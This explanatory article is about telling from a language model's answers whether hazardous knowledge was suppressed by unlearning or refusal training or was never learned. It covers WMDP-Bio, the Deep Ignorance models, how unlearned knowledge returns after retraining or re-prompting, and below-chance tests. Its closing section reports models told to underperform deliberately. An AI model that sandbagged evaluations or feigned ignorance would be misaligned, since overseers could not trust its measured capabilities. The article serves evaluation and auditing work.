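# How to tell from a language model's answers whether knowledge was suppressed or never learned

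## Absent, unlearned and withheld knowledge

A language model can fail a question because the answer wasn't in its training data, because later training removed or hid the answer, or because its developer trained it to decline. Developers deliberately cause all three for hazardous subjects, such as parts of virology. Someone outside the company usually has to judge which one happened using only the model's answers and, sometimes, the probabilities behind them.

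Suppose a few made-up documents say that copper gives Tarrow blue, an invented pottery glaze, its colour. Three models are asked which metal does this, with cobalt, copper, iron and manganese as the options. None of them answers copper, so a scorer marks all three as failures. The first model trained without the documents and picks cobalt, a sensible guess because cobalt is the usual source of blue in glazes. The second trained on the documents, then went through unlearning, and picks iron. The third also trained on them, but its developer later taught it to refuse questions about Tarrow glazes, and it replies that it cannot help.

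The first model's knowledge is *absent*, meaning that the model does not hold it, in this case because the training data left it out. *Suppressed* knowledge is knowledge that a model learned and still holds in recoverable form but does not show in ordinary answers. It is called *withheld* when the model declines to answer. The second model is harder to classify because "unlearned" describes what the developer did and does not specify the result. The procedure may have removed the model's knowledge of copper completely, or it may only have made that knowledge hard to reach, in which case the knowledge is suppressed.

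The usual standard for complete unlearning is a model retrained from scratch without the material. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, define unlearning as bringing a model's output distribution as close as possible to that of the retrained model. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, reviewed work up to the middle of 2026 and found no family of methods that reliably meets this standard.

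### Why the cause matters

Suppressed knowledge can come back, sometimes after very little work. The post *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* describes a direct test by Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger. They chose facts so that learning some should not help a model guess the others, such as the years of unrelated events. They applied an unlearning method to all of the facts, retrained the model on some, and tested it on the rest. After retraining, no method they tried came close to halving accuracy on the remaining facts, whereas a model that had lost them should have scored near chance.

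Retraining can restore suppressed knowledge even when the training text is not about that topic. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) continued training their models on ordinary encyclopaedia text. Models whose biology knowledge they had suppressed by circuit breaking, a method explained below, quickly recovered it, while models that had never seen the biology documents did not improve.

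A change of prompt may be enough to recover the knowledge, though the evidence for this is less clean. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Pan and Wang (2026) applied two unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its accuracy on a four-option biology test fell from 66.9% to about 25%, the score expected from random guessing. When they asked the model to reconsider each answer, without hinting at whether it was right, accuracy rose to 41.5% after one method and 47.8% after the other. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the same test, so some of the apparent return of knowledge may be a recovered skill at guessing on multiple-choice tests.

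As of 2025, according to O'Brien and colleagues, several leading developers had mentioned filtering their training data for harmful content, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. A developer's claim to have filtered its data may be false, or the filter may have missed a good deal. A low score on hazardous questions doesn't rule out either possibility, since unlearning or refusal training could also have produced it.

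### Filtering and refusal training

Data filtering means removing documents on a topic before training. *Deep Ignorance* describes a pipeline that can do this at scale. A keyword list picks out suspect documents with little compute, and a small trained classifier then determines which of them to drop. A stricter version skipped the classifier and dropped everything the keyword list caught, about 8% of the documents in the main training phase. Filtering doesn't specify how the finished model should answer, so the model handles a question on the missing topic like any other unfamiliar question, generally by guessing from related material it has learned.

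Refusal training happens late in a model's development. The developer collects requests on the topic, pairs each with a reply such as "I can't help with that" or "I don't know", and trains the model to make those replies more probable. Unlike most of the methods here, refusal training supplies a replacement answer. Ren and colleagues class it as suppression by design, because it doesn't aim to erase the fact. The refusals can also spread to other topics. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Negative Preference Optimization* that models trained to say "I don't know" about certain invented authors tended to say it about commonsense questions too.

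### How the unlearning methods work

Most unlearning methods use two sets of text. The forget set contains what the developer wants removed, and the retain set contains material on which the model's behavior should not change.

The simplest method is gradient ascent. Ordinary training adjusts a model to make the training text more probable. Gradient ascent reverses this adjustment on the forget set, making that text less probable. The method has no built-in stopping point, and Zhang and colleagues found that the model soon loses its general usefulness and ends up producing gibberish or repeated words.

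Their alternative, negative preference optimization (NPO), puts a brake on this. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{forget set}}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a question, $y$ is its old answer, and $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the model under training and the original model give that answer. The loss falls as the old answer becomes less probable than it was in the original model, but never below zero. The update for each answer is the gradient ascent update multiplied by a weight, which starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less probable, at a rate controlled by $\beta$.

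The weight shrinks slowly, however. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a value that researchers use, it is still about two thirds when the old answer has become a thousand times less probable. At that point "copper" may already be far less probable than it would be for a model never trained on anything about Tarrow blue, and the loss keeps lowering its probability.

When the unlearning objective includes a retain term, the model typically gives a fluent wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues found this on TOFU, a benchmark of biographies of invented authors, where their models' answers had the structure of the correct sentence but the wrong facts.

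Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) leaves the output probabilities alone and works on the model's internal activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, gave it this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t}\lVert M_{\text{new}}(t)-c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert^2\right]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t}\lVert M_{\text{new}}(t)-M_{\text{old}}(t)\rVert^2\right]$$

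$M_{\text{new}}(t)$ and $M_{\text{old}}(t)$ are the activations at one chosen layer for the token $t$ (a word or piece of a word), in the model under training and in the original. $L_f$ and $L_r$ are the numbers of tokens in the forget-set and retain-set passages. The vector $\mathbf{u}$ is a fixed random direction, $c$ sets how far along it the activations should go, and $\alpha$ sets how much the retain set counts. The first term pushes the activations for every forget-set token towards one arbitrary point, and the second keeps those for retain-set text close to their original values. Later layers then receive much the same meaningless input whatever the question. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) argues that this makes the next-token scores close to random, with low confidence, and the answers nonsensical or wrong. On multiple-choice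 questions, accuracy should therefore be close to chance. Li and colleagues adjusted only three layers, and they concede that RMU may obscure knowledge more than it removes it.

Circuit breaking is related to RMU and also aims to scramble the model's processing of a topic. O'Brien and colleagues describe it as training small additions at several layers to make the activations for harmful text orthogonal (at right angles) to the original ones, while activations for harmless text stay the same. This naturally leads to broken or uninformative answers on the topic.

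None of these four objectives specifies what the model should answer instead. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) notes this about NPO, and it is equally true of the objectives that use a random direction or a right angle. This is probably the main reason why testing from outside might work at all. An ignorant model says "cobalt" because of everything else it has learned about glazes. An unlearned model's answer is a by-product of training it away from "copper", so it is unlikely to match the ignorant model's guesses over hundreds of questions. A developer could train a model to reproduce those guesses, and some newer methods are designed to do this.

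### WMDP-Bio and what an evaluator can see

The standard test in this area is WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the benchmark that Li and colleagues published along with RMU. It has 1,273 of the benchmark's 3,668 four-option questions. Specialists wrote the questions about precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge and screened out anything sensitive, so the questions serve as a proxy for that knowledge without containing it. The evaluator counts whichever of the letters A to D the model gives the highest probability as its answer, and chance level is 25%. In Li and colleagues' trial, RMU lowered the score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 63.7% to 31.2%, while its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

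Some services return only text, while others also report the probability the model assigned to each option. *Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) shows why this difference matters. Kaleem taught two small models the birthplaces of invented people, each born in one of twelve cities. Some copies then went through unlearning with their lower layers frozen, so the facts certainly remained inside. Other copies had never learned about those people. Judged by their chosen answers, the two groups were nearly indistinguishable, with scores between 0.51 and 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation.

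The copies could be told apart by the probability they gave the true city. In the smaller model, GPT-2 Small, the never-taught copy gave it an average log-probability of −9 nats, or roughly one chance in eight thousand. (A nat is one unit of natural logarithm, a factor of about 2.7 in probability.) The copies with frozen layers gave it −28 and −46 nats. There is no reason to expect a model that was never trained on facts about a person to rank that person's real birthplace so far below other cities. Copies unlearned with ordinary NPO, or with RMU in the larger model, also fell below the never-taught level.

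Part of that drop was general damage, since NPO also lowered the log-probability of answers about people whom no copy had learned about, by 10 to 17 nats. But it fell further for answers about the forgotten people in every unlearned model.

The models had at most 600 million parameters and each fact was a single word, so the size of the effect may not carry over to large systems. An outsider would also need a matched model that never learned the facts for comparison, and could not see a value like −46 if the service returned only the few most likely tokens.

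### What counts as evidence

An observation is evidence of suppression only to the extent that it is more likely if the knowledge was suppressed than if the model never learned it. The ratio of these two probabilities is called the likelihood ratio, and it doesn't need a numerical value until there are several signs to combine. A wrong answer about Tarrow blue is about as likely in either case, so it is almost no evidence. Garbled text is stronger evidence of suppression if the model writes fluently about every other glaze, because a gap in the training data gives no obvious reason for garbling. A refusal is weaker evidence than garbled text but stronger than a wrong answer. It shows that someone trained the model to refuse, but a model can learn to refuse questions whose answers it never knew. If the model makes the same reasonable mistakes as models known to lack knowledge of the topic,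 it becomes more likely that it never learned the topic either.

All of this depends on knowing how a model that never learned the facts would answer the same questions, which is easy to get wrong. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) taught invented facts to nine small open models and built counterparts that were never taught them. When they rebuilt a counterpart from scratch, its scores on individual facts typically moved by up to 0.9 nats, and in one model family by up to 2.9. A difference of that size is therefore not evidence that a model knows a fact.

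A model can also appear to know something it never learned. On TOFU, a model that had never seen the removed biographies still assigned their answers fairly high probability, because it had learned the style from the other biographies. Its loss (negative log-probability) on those answers was 0.5 to 2 nats, compared with about 8 for entirely new questions.

Suppression can leave a fact either less or more probable than it would be in a model that was never taught it. Yang and Yeung found that gradient ascent and NPO could push the loss on removed facts well above the never-taught level. But when they reworded the questions, unlearned models that a common test had rated adequate had a loss on the facts 2.8 nats below that level, so the answers were still too probable for a model that had never learned them. Kaleem cites this gap as a match for the very low probabilities in the birthplace experiment,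 but it is in the opposite direction. The probability of "copper" may likewise be suspiciously low or high depending on how the question is worded.

### When the categories mix

Models will often fall under more than one heading. O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to some of their filtered models and found that the combination resisted certain attacks better than either measure alone. A commercial developer that filters its data will very likely add refusal training as well. Such a model may decline a question or answer it incoherently even if it never learned the answer, so signs of suppression training do not refute a claim of filtering. Filters also miss some documents. A document that mentions Tarrow blue once, in a passage about something else, may get past the keyword list, and the model may then know one fact about the glaze but not the rest.

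Even full access to a model does not always show whether knowledge was suppressed or never learned. When Kaleem used simple classifiers to read the NPO models' activations, they detected no more trace of the birthplaces than in a never-taught model, yet the NPO models relearned the birthplaces much faster than a never-taught model could learn them. Someone who has only the answers is safer asking separately, for each part of a topic, whether the model ever learned the material and whether later training changed how it responds.

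## How a model that never learned a topic answers

To interpret a score on a test of hazardous knowledge, an evaluator needs to know what a model without the knowledge would score. On a four-choice test, such a model can score much higher than 25%, depending on the questions, because it can make educated guesses, like cobalt for Tarrow blue. Researchers often assume it would score at chance level. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025), for instance, uses 25% for WMDP-Bio and treats lower accuracy as more successful forgetting.

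The most reliable way to find the true figure is to train a second model in the same way, on the same data with the topic removed, and give both models the same test. Few people can afford this. O'Brien and colleagues, who did it for *Deep Ignorance*, had a $476,000 computing contract, and their models are small by current standards.

### The Deep Ignorance models

Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens of text. The first 500 billion came from the general web. The last 50 billion, in a phase the researchers call annealing, mixed web text with scientific papers, encyclopaedia articles and a large collection of worked questions and instructions.

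One model was trained on all the documents. The strong filter used only the keyword list and dropped every document that contained at least two of its 6,178 terms. This removed 9.4% of documents from the annealing phase, slightly more than from the main phase. The weak filter was identical in the main phase, but in the annealing phase the classifier decided which of the flagged documents to drop, which removed only 5.0% of all documents in that phase. Training for the filtered models repeated some of the remaining text, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens. The training was otherwise the same, so O'Brien and colleagues can attribute differences in the scores to the missing documents. They trained only one model per setting, though, so some of the smaller differences may be noise. The filters did little harm to performance on other topics. On MMLU, a broad exam in 57 subjects,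 all three models scored between 43% and 45%.

For comparison, the researchers used circuit breaking to suppress the biology knowledge of the finished unfiltered model. In one version they added latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's activations to bring out the unwanted answers while training the model not to give them.

### Why WMDP-Bio needed correcting

The right answers in WMDP-Bio presumably include more qualifications than the wrong ones, which would explain why always choosing the longest option scores 46%. If the options for Tarrow blue were "cobalt", "iron", "manganese" and "copper, which turns blue only if the glaze is alkaline", someone who has never heard of Tarrow could pick the last one from its length. A test's shortcut score is the score a model can reach from such clues without knowing the topic.

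To measure how much such clues help, O'Brien and colleagues gave three open models the answer options from WMDP-Bio without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.7%, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. Llama 3.3 is unlikely to have memorised the answers, since its training data reportedly ends three months before WMDP-Bio was published.

The researchers then made two corrected tests. For the first, which they call robust, they removed the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly from the options alone, leaving 868. Some clues survive, because questions that only one or two of the models could guess were kept. Subtracting the 405 from each model's total correct answers shows that Llama 3.3 still gets about 34% of the remaining questions right without seeing them, and the other two get 29% and 27%. A model whose guesses played no part in the selection would probably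 do somewhat better.

The other corrected test consists of 1,076 cloze questions, for which the model never sees the options side by side. The evaluator puts each candidate answer after the question in turn and computes

$$s(a)=\frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{t}\log p(a_t\mid q,a_{<t})$$

where $q$ is the question, $a_t$ is the $t$-th token of the answer $a$, and $|a|$ is the answer's length. The answer with the highest $s$ counts as the model's choice. Dividing by the length keeps short answers from winning merely because they contain fewer tokens to predict. The researchers left out 197 questions that make no sense without a list, such as those with "all of the above" among the options.

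### What the models scored

The scores of the circuit-broken models come from the page that accompanies the released models, EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*. (EleutherAI is the research group that led the project.)

| Model | Full test (1,273) | Robust multiple choice (868) | Cloze (1,076) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 43.0% | 36.3% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 35.4% | 24.4% |
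| Weak filter | 41.2% | 34.0% | 26.8% |
| Unfiltered, circuit breaking | not reported | 29.5% | 29.1% |
| Unfiltered, circuit breaking and latent adversarial training | not reported | 27.4% | 24.4% |
| Strong filter, circuit breaking | not reported | 25.0% | 26.1% |
| Weak filter, circuit breaking | not reported | 25.5% | 26.8% |

A model of this kind that never learned the topic can be expected to score about 40% on the full test. The unfiltered model scored 28 points above chance, and the filtered models, which were trained without the relevant documents, kept more than half of that margin. On the 405 guessable questions alone, the filtered models scored 49% and 57%.

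Even on the robust questions, the filtered models scored 34% and 35%. With 868 questions, the standard error of a chance score is about 1.5 points, so luck doesn't explain these results. The remaining clues probably account for part of them, and general biology helps a model discard absurd options. The filters also missed some documents, a problem *DETER* (2026) also notes for medical text. The amount they miss matters, since a model trained with a much laxer filter, which dropped only about 1% of documents in the main phase and 2% in the annealing phase, scored 38.0% on the robust questions and 29.4% on cloze.

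The near-chance cloze scores suggest that the documents missed by the two main filters taught the models little. I would not rely on this too heavily, however, because cloze is an insensitive test. Even the unfiltered model scored only 36% on it, 11 points above chance.

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the filtered models scored lower because they had less practice with multiple-choice questions. They trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on nearly 99,000 more documents in that format, after removing any that contained listed biology terms. Both gained about two points, and the gap between them stayed at about ten. Scores can also rise without new knowledge. When they trained filtered models on biology papers that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had rewritten to be false, scores on the biology tests often went up. The researchers suspect that the false papers made the models better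 at exploiting clues in biology questions.

The circuit-broken models scored lower than the filtered ones on multiple choice, even though the filtered models never learned the material. This is probably because circuit breaking disrupts the processing of any text about the topic, including the answer options, so the model can no longer use the clues in them. The last two rows of the table support this. The filtered models had little knowledge to suppress, yet circuit breaking lowered their multiple-choice scores from about 35% to 25% and left their cloze scores near chance. Part of this drop came from broader damage, since the strongly filtered model also lost almost four points on MMLU. When latent adversarial training was added, multiple-choice scores fell less, to 28% and 30%.

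O'Brien and colleagues conclude that filtering keeps cloze scores slightly lower than circuit breaking does. This is true of plain circuit breaking, but the version with latent adversarial training ties with the strong filter at 24.4%. Cloze scores therefore do little here to distinguish suppressed knowledge from knowledge that was never learned. Multiple-choice scores distinguish them better, since a model that never learned the topic scored well above chance and one with suppressed knowledge scored closer to chance. Some of this evidence is thin because the gap between the weak filter and plain circuit breaking is only about two standard errors, and the study covers one topic and one model size.

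### Free answers and probabilities

The Deep Ignorance models can't show how an ignorant model writes, because they had no chat training, and EleutherAI warns that they often repeat themselves and don't follow instructions. The best evidence on open-ended answers comes from Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, with medicine as the missing topic. For some models they dropped whole documents, and for others they removed only the medical words and phrases, either by hiding them or by not training the model to predict them.

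After chat training, the largest models answered common health questions, and Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers. Removing medical words from the training data cut correctness at least tenfold, and relevance and coherence by a factor of three or four. Removing whole documents lowered the scores less. Some answers were fluent and false, such as the claim that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer or heart disease. Others broke down, and one model classed bone cysts as bacteria and then repeated "bacteria" over and over. A model that never learned a topic can therefore produce broken text as well as confabulation (a fluent, specific and false answer), at least if it is small and has almost never had to produce the topic's vocabulary.

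Rathi and Radford's filtered models scored near chance on two multiple-choice medical exams, unlike the filtered models tested on WMDP-Bio. The exams may contain fewer clues, or models of this size may be too weak to use them. Either way, an evaluator can't assume that an ignorance score measured with one model on one test holds for another model or test.

A model can have a higher loss on a topic than one that never learned it, which an evaluator can detect if they can see the model's probabilities. A model that Rathi and Radford had unlearned with RMU started with a much higher loss on medical text than any of their filtered models. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports something similar for a method that gathers biology knowledge in one part of the network during training and then deletes that part. The resulting model had a higher loss on biology text than models trained on filtered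 data, and the increase was spread over many tokens rather than concentrated in a few extreme ones. A model that has never read about a topic can still predict the grammar, the common words and whatever follows from neighbouring subjects, so a loss well above that level needs some explanation other than missing data.

### Models that reason before answering

The filtered models in both studies answer immediately. Many current models reason through a question first, so they can reach answers they never learned. Suppose the question mentions that Tarrow is an alkaline glaze. A model with no information about Tarrow could reason that iron usually gives greens and browns, manganese gives purples, copper gives turquoise or blue in alkaline glazes, and cobalt seems too obvious for an exam question. It would then answer "copper" from general chemistry and a guess about how exam questions are written.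 An answer worked out this way may matter as much as a remembered one to someone worried about misuse, but it doesn't show whether the developer removed the documents.

In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave twelve models only the answer options for 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. All the models scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on a test of school science. Asking for reasoning significantly raised these options-only scores in 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark, though usually not by much. When the models were also given the questions, it raised scores in 25 of the 36.

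The models' written reasoning suggests how they chose correct answers from the options alone. Some relied on shallow cues, like choosing 1.5 because it looked the messiest of the numbers. More often, models recalled facts about the options, eliminated false ones, or guessed the missing question and answered that. On the science test, the guessed question matched the real one 83% of the time when the model chose correctly and 9% of the time when it chose wrongly. The reasoning passed Balepur and colleagues' consistency checks, but they treat it only as soft evidence of how the models reached their answers.

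How much does seeing the options add in total? Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, asked 27 models the same questions with and without them. If a model answers a share $A_{FT}$ of the questions correctly in free text and guesses blindly on the rest, its expected score with $k$ options is $A_{FT}+(1-A_{FT})/k$. The excess over this is

$$E=\left(A_{MC}-\frac{1}{k}\right)-A_{FT}\cdot\frac{k-1}{k}$$

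where $A_{MC}$ is the score with the options shown. A model with 10% in free text should get 32.5% on four options. If it gets 45%, the excess is 12.5 points. Large models that could reason after seeing the options tended to score significantly above their free-text results, and harder wrong options didn't reliably prevent this. What did reduce the excess was replacing one option in every question with "No other option is correct", and making that the right answer in one question out of $k$, so that elimination became less dependable. Some of the excess may be real knowledge that a model recognises but can't recall unaided, so $E$ is better read as an upper estimate of guesswork.

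I know of no study in this literature that trained a version of a large reasoning model on data with the topic filtered out, so we can only infer what such a model would score on WMDP-Bio. Its score would very likely be above the 40% that the small filtered models got, and could be well above it.

### Building a standard without a filtered twin

An evaluator testing a commercial model will have to estimate its ignorance score indirectly. The easiest check is to answer the questions using mechanical rules, such as always choosing the longest option. This measures how much the questions give away their answers, but it doesn't give the ignorance score. The filtered Deep Ignorance models scored 40% and 41% on a test where the longest-option rule gets 46%, so they weren't making full use of even that clue.

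In an options-only run, the evaluator removes the questions and asks for a best guess on every item, with the same reasoning settings as in the real test. As an estimate of how a model that never learned the topic would score, the result is too low to the extent that such a model could work something out from the question. It is too high if the tested model knows the topic, because it can recognise the false options as false. On WMDP-Bio the estimate was too high. The three open models scored 50% to 55% from the options alone, whereas the filtered models scored about 40% with the questions included. The open models were also several times larger, which must explain some of the difference.

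If the suspect model's developer has used RMU or circuit breaking, the options alone may trigger the disruption and lower the model's score on this test. Running the test on several other models as well guards against this. A model that has memorised the benchmark may recognise an item from its options, and Balepur and colleagues could not rule this out for their own results. They also regard their options-only scores as a lower bound, since better prompts might raise them. O'Brien and colleagues have already published the WMDP-Bio questions with the likely shortcuts marked, along with the cloze version.

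**Comparable models.** The Deep Ignorance models are public, and their answers show both which mistakes an ignorant model makes and how many. But a larger model with chat training will guess better than they do, so their scores are too low a standard for it. Most other open models have probably learned the topic, so their scores show how an informed model does. In the comparison by O'Brien and colleagues, six popular models with 4 to 8 billion parameters scored between 61% and 72% on the full test.

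Test-taking skill also varies between models that know about the same amount. Gemma-3 4B and the unfiltered Deep Ignorance model scored almost the same on cloze (36.2% and 36.3%), but Gemma scored eight points higher on the full multiple-choice test. A standard taken from another model can therefore easily be wrong by eight points.

A smaller model from the same developer could also serve as the comparison. Rathi and Radford found that their largest document-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computing power. A much smaller model might therefore know about as little of the topic as a filtered version of the full-size model would. But it would also be worse at everything else, including guessing, so the standard would again be too low.

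**Questions about invented or very obscure topics** are the only substitute that measures how the suspect model itself guesses on complete questions. The evaluator writes questions about things that don't exist, matching the real test's format, option lengths and amount of information per question. To check the match, the evaluator can score both sets by always picking the longest option, and then by showing the model only the options. Each method should give similar scores on the two sets.

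The main weakness of invented facts is that they have no connection to the rest of science. A good reasoner can sometimes work out a real answer, as with copper in an alkaline glaze, but can't work out an arbitrary one, so the standard will be too low. The evaluator can make the invented facts follow from real principles, but must then decide how guessable to make them. Obscure real topics have natural connections, but the model may have read about them, which would make the standard too high. Findings published after the model's training data ends are safer.

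Style also affects the results, especially probabilities. Yang and Yeung found that a model never taught a topic can still assign fairly high probability to unseen answers just because their style is familiar. If the invented questions are in an unfamiliar style, a model that never learned the real topic will appear to have learned it.

An evaluator needs about 700 questions in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 34% and 27%, which is roughly the gap between the weak filter and the stronger version of circuit breaking.

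Suppose a commercial model scores 38% on 700 questions about Tarrow glazes. The longest-option rule scores 41% on the same questions, and an options-only run scores 33%. On 700 matched questions about glazes the evaluator made up, the model scores 36%. The model may well have learned nothing about Tarrow glazes, even though 38% is well above the 25% expected from random guessing, because it could get a similar score without knowing anything about them. A score of 27% would be much harder to explain by ignorance, because the model scores nine points higher than that on the made-up glazes.

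## Multiple-choice scores below chance

A model that never learned the material should usually score about 25% or higher on a four-option test. A model that scores well below that must have some information about which answers are right, because it avoids them more often than a guesser would. Psychologists use the same argument to test people who say they have lost their memory.

### Tests of feigned memory loss

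In symptom validity testing, the examiner writes questions about something the person claims not to remember, offers two answers to each, and asks the person to guess when unsure. Someone with no memory of it should get about 50 out of 100 right, and has less than one chance in 500 of getting 35 or fewer. A person who scores 35 has probably recognised many of the right answers and avoided them.

Few people who feign memory loss score below chance. Williamson (2007), in *Neurocognitive impairment*, calls a below-chance score the nearest thing to proof of malingering short of a confession, but adds that very few of the patients who fail validity tests have one. Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019), in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders*, report that in laboratory studies, looking for below-chance scores catches 40% to 60% of the volunteers who feign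 a problem and clears about 95% of genuine cases. About 40% of the volunteers deliberately choose wrong answers, while 45% to 50% work out what the examiner is looking for and mix right and wrong answers to score near chance. A score near 50% is therefore weak evidence that the memory is really gone.

Clinicians have found ways to catch more people who feign impairment. In *Rates of below-chance performance in forced-choice symptom validity tests*, Greve, Binder and Bianchini (2009) compared three tests on 1,032 people with alleged brain injuries, toxic exposure or chronic pain. Giving several tests produced a below-chance result more often than giving one, and harder-looking sections produced more of these results than easier-looking ones. Clinicians can also set the pass mark well above chance, because people with real brain injuries often do well on these tests. In *Using the yes/no recognition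 response pattern to detect memory malingering*, pass marks of this kind caught 14 of 20 feigning volunteers on one test and 16 on another, and nobody who answered honestly failed.

Evaluators of language models can make the same adjustment. The filtered Deep Ignorance models scored 34% and 35% on the robust WMDP-Bio questions, so a score above 25% can still be suspiciously low.

The clinical argument applies only in part, because an unlearned model has no intent to deceive. If it scores below chance, the likely cause is its training. Gradient ascent and NPO lower the probability of the old answer, and if they push "copper" below the three wrong metals, the model will choose it less often than random guessing would. RMU and circuit breaking should instead give a score near chance.

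Developers also have a reason to stop at 25%. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) treats accuracy close to 25% on WMDP as successful unlearning. A developer who adjusts a method until it reaches that figure will rarely produce a model that scores far below it.

### The binomial test

Suppose an ignorant model has the same probability $p$ of getting each of $n$ questions right, and its answers are independent. The probability that it gets $x$ or fewer right is

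$$P(X\le x)=\sum_{i=0}^{x}\binom{n}{i}p^{i}(1-p)^{n-i}$$

If a model guesses blindly on $n$ questions and has probability $p$ of getting each one right, its expected number of right answers is $np$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{np(1-p)}$. For the 868 robust WMDP-Bio questions, where $p = 0.25$, the expected number is 217 and the standard deviation is about 12.8. The chance of guessing 187 or fewer right is less than 1%, so a score of 21.5% or lower is significantly below chance at the 1% level.

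The cut-off rises if an ignorant model would do better than blind guessing:

| Assumed ignorant score | Expected right answers | Standard deviation | Significant at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 217 | 12.8 | 187 or fewer (21.5%) |
| 30% | 260 | 13.5 | 228 or fewer (26.3%) |
| 34% | 295 | 14.0 | 262 or fewer (30.2%) |

If an ignorant model would score 30%, even a chance score of 25% is suspicious, because such a model would score that low less than once in a thousand tries. The circuit-broken Deep Ignorance models scored between 25.0% and 29.5% on these questions. None scored below chance, but all scored below the cut-off for an expected score of 34%, which is roughly what the weakly filtered model scored.

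These cut-offs assume that the ignorant score is known exactly, but the evaluator has to estimate it, perhaps from matched questions about invented glazes. If the 30% comes from another 868 questions, it has its own sampling error. A gap of five points is then only about 2.3 standard errors, and the chance of seeing such a gap by luck rises to about one in a hundred.

**How much avoidance the test can detect.** Suppose a model knows and avoids the right answer on a share $f$ of the questions, and guesses blindly on the rest. With $k$ options it should score $(1-f)/k$. Measured in standard deviations, its expected distance below chance is

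$$z=f\sqrt{\frac{n}{k-1}}$$

With 868 four-option questions, $z$ reaches the 1% level when $f$ is about 14%. The unfiltered Deep Ignorance model scored 43% on these questions, the expected score for a model that knows 24% of the answers and guesses the rest. If it avoided every answer it knew, its score would fall to 19%, low enough to detect. If it avoided only half of them and guessed on the other questions, it would score about 22%, and the test would miss the avoidance more than half the time.

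Suppression is easier to detect with fewer answer options. If the evaluator keeps only the right answer and one wrong one, the model that avoids half of what it knows should score 3.5 standard deviations below chance, compared with 2.0 with four options and 1.2 with ten. The evaluator then has to re-estimate the score expected from an ignorant model, since removing options also changes how easy the questions are to guess.

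**Ignorant models can also score below chance.** *Second Language Acquisition of Neural Language Models* (2023) notes that models can score close to 0% on some two-option grammar tests because they have settled on a wrong rule. Nobody had suppressed the right one. Something similar could happen with the Tarrow glazes, where an ignorant model picks cobalt. If most of the questions had a tempting wrong answer like this, a model making sensible guesses would score lower than one choosing at random. It would also tend to make the same mistake on related questions, so its answers wouldn't be independent and its score would vary more than the binomial formula predicts.

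The evaluator's choices can also lower the score. If the evaluator removes every question that a model answers correctly from the options alone, the model will score 0% on the remaining questions when it sees only their options. In cloze scoring, forgetting to divide an answer's log-probability by its length favors short answers. This could push a model that lacks the knowledge below chance on WMDP-Bio, where the longest option is often correct.

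The best check is to give the same questions, scored the same way, to models known to lack the knowledge. If they score equally far below 25%, the questions are probably the cause of the low scores.

### What models do when told to fail

If below-chance scores were a reliable sign of hidden knowledge, a model that knows the answers would score below chance when told to do badly. Cacioli (2026) tested this in *Below-Chance Blindness*, a preregistered pilot study. Three small models (Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini) answered 500 questions in each of four subjects under four kinds of instruction, for a total of 24,000 answers. Every question had ten options, so chance was 10%.

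One instruction told the models to underperform deliberately, as if they were much weaker. Cacioli had decided beforehand to count the idea as supported only if at least 3 of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below 10%. None did, and the lowest score was 15.6%, from Llama on law.

The instruction to fail had little effect on Qwen and Phi, which gave the same answer as under ordinary instructions between 61% and 89% of the time, depending on the subject. Llama got worse, mainly because it began to favour certain letters, answering E to 32% of the questions and F to 26%. On physics questions where E was correct, it scored 33 points higher when told to fail than when answering normally.

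Telling the models to pick the option least likely to be correct had a much stronger effect. On about 167 questions per subject, Qwen fell to 2.4% in economics, where it normally scored 54.6%, and Phi fell to 3.0% in both economics and psychology. In law, Qwen scored 12.0% and Phi 8.4%, too close to 10% to count as avoidance. Llama never fell below 10%. Qwen and Phi could therefore avoid right answers when told exactly how, but a general request to underperform didn't make them do so.

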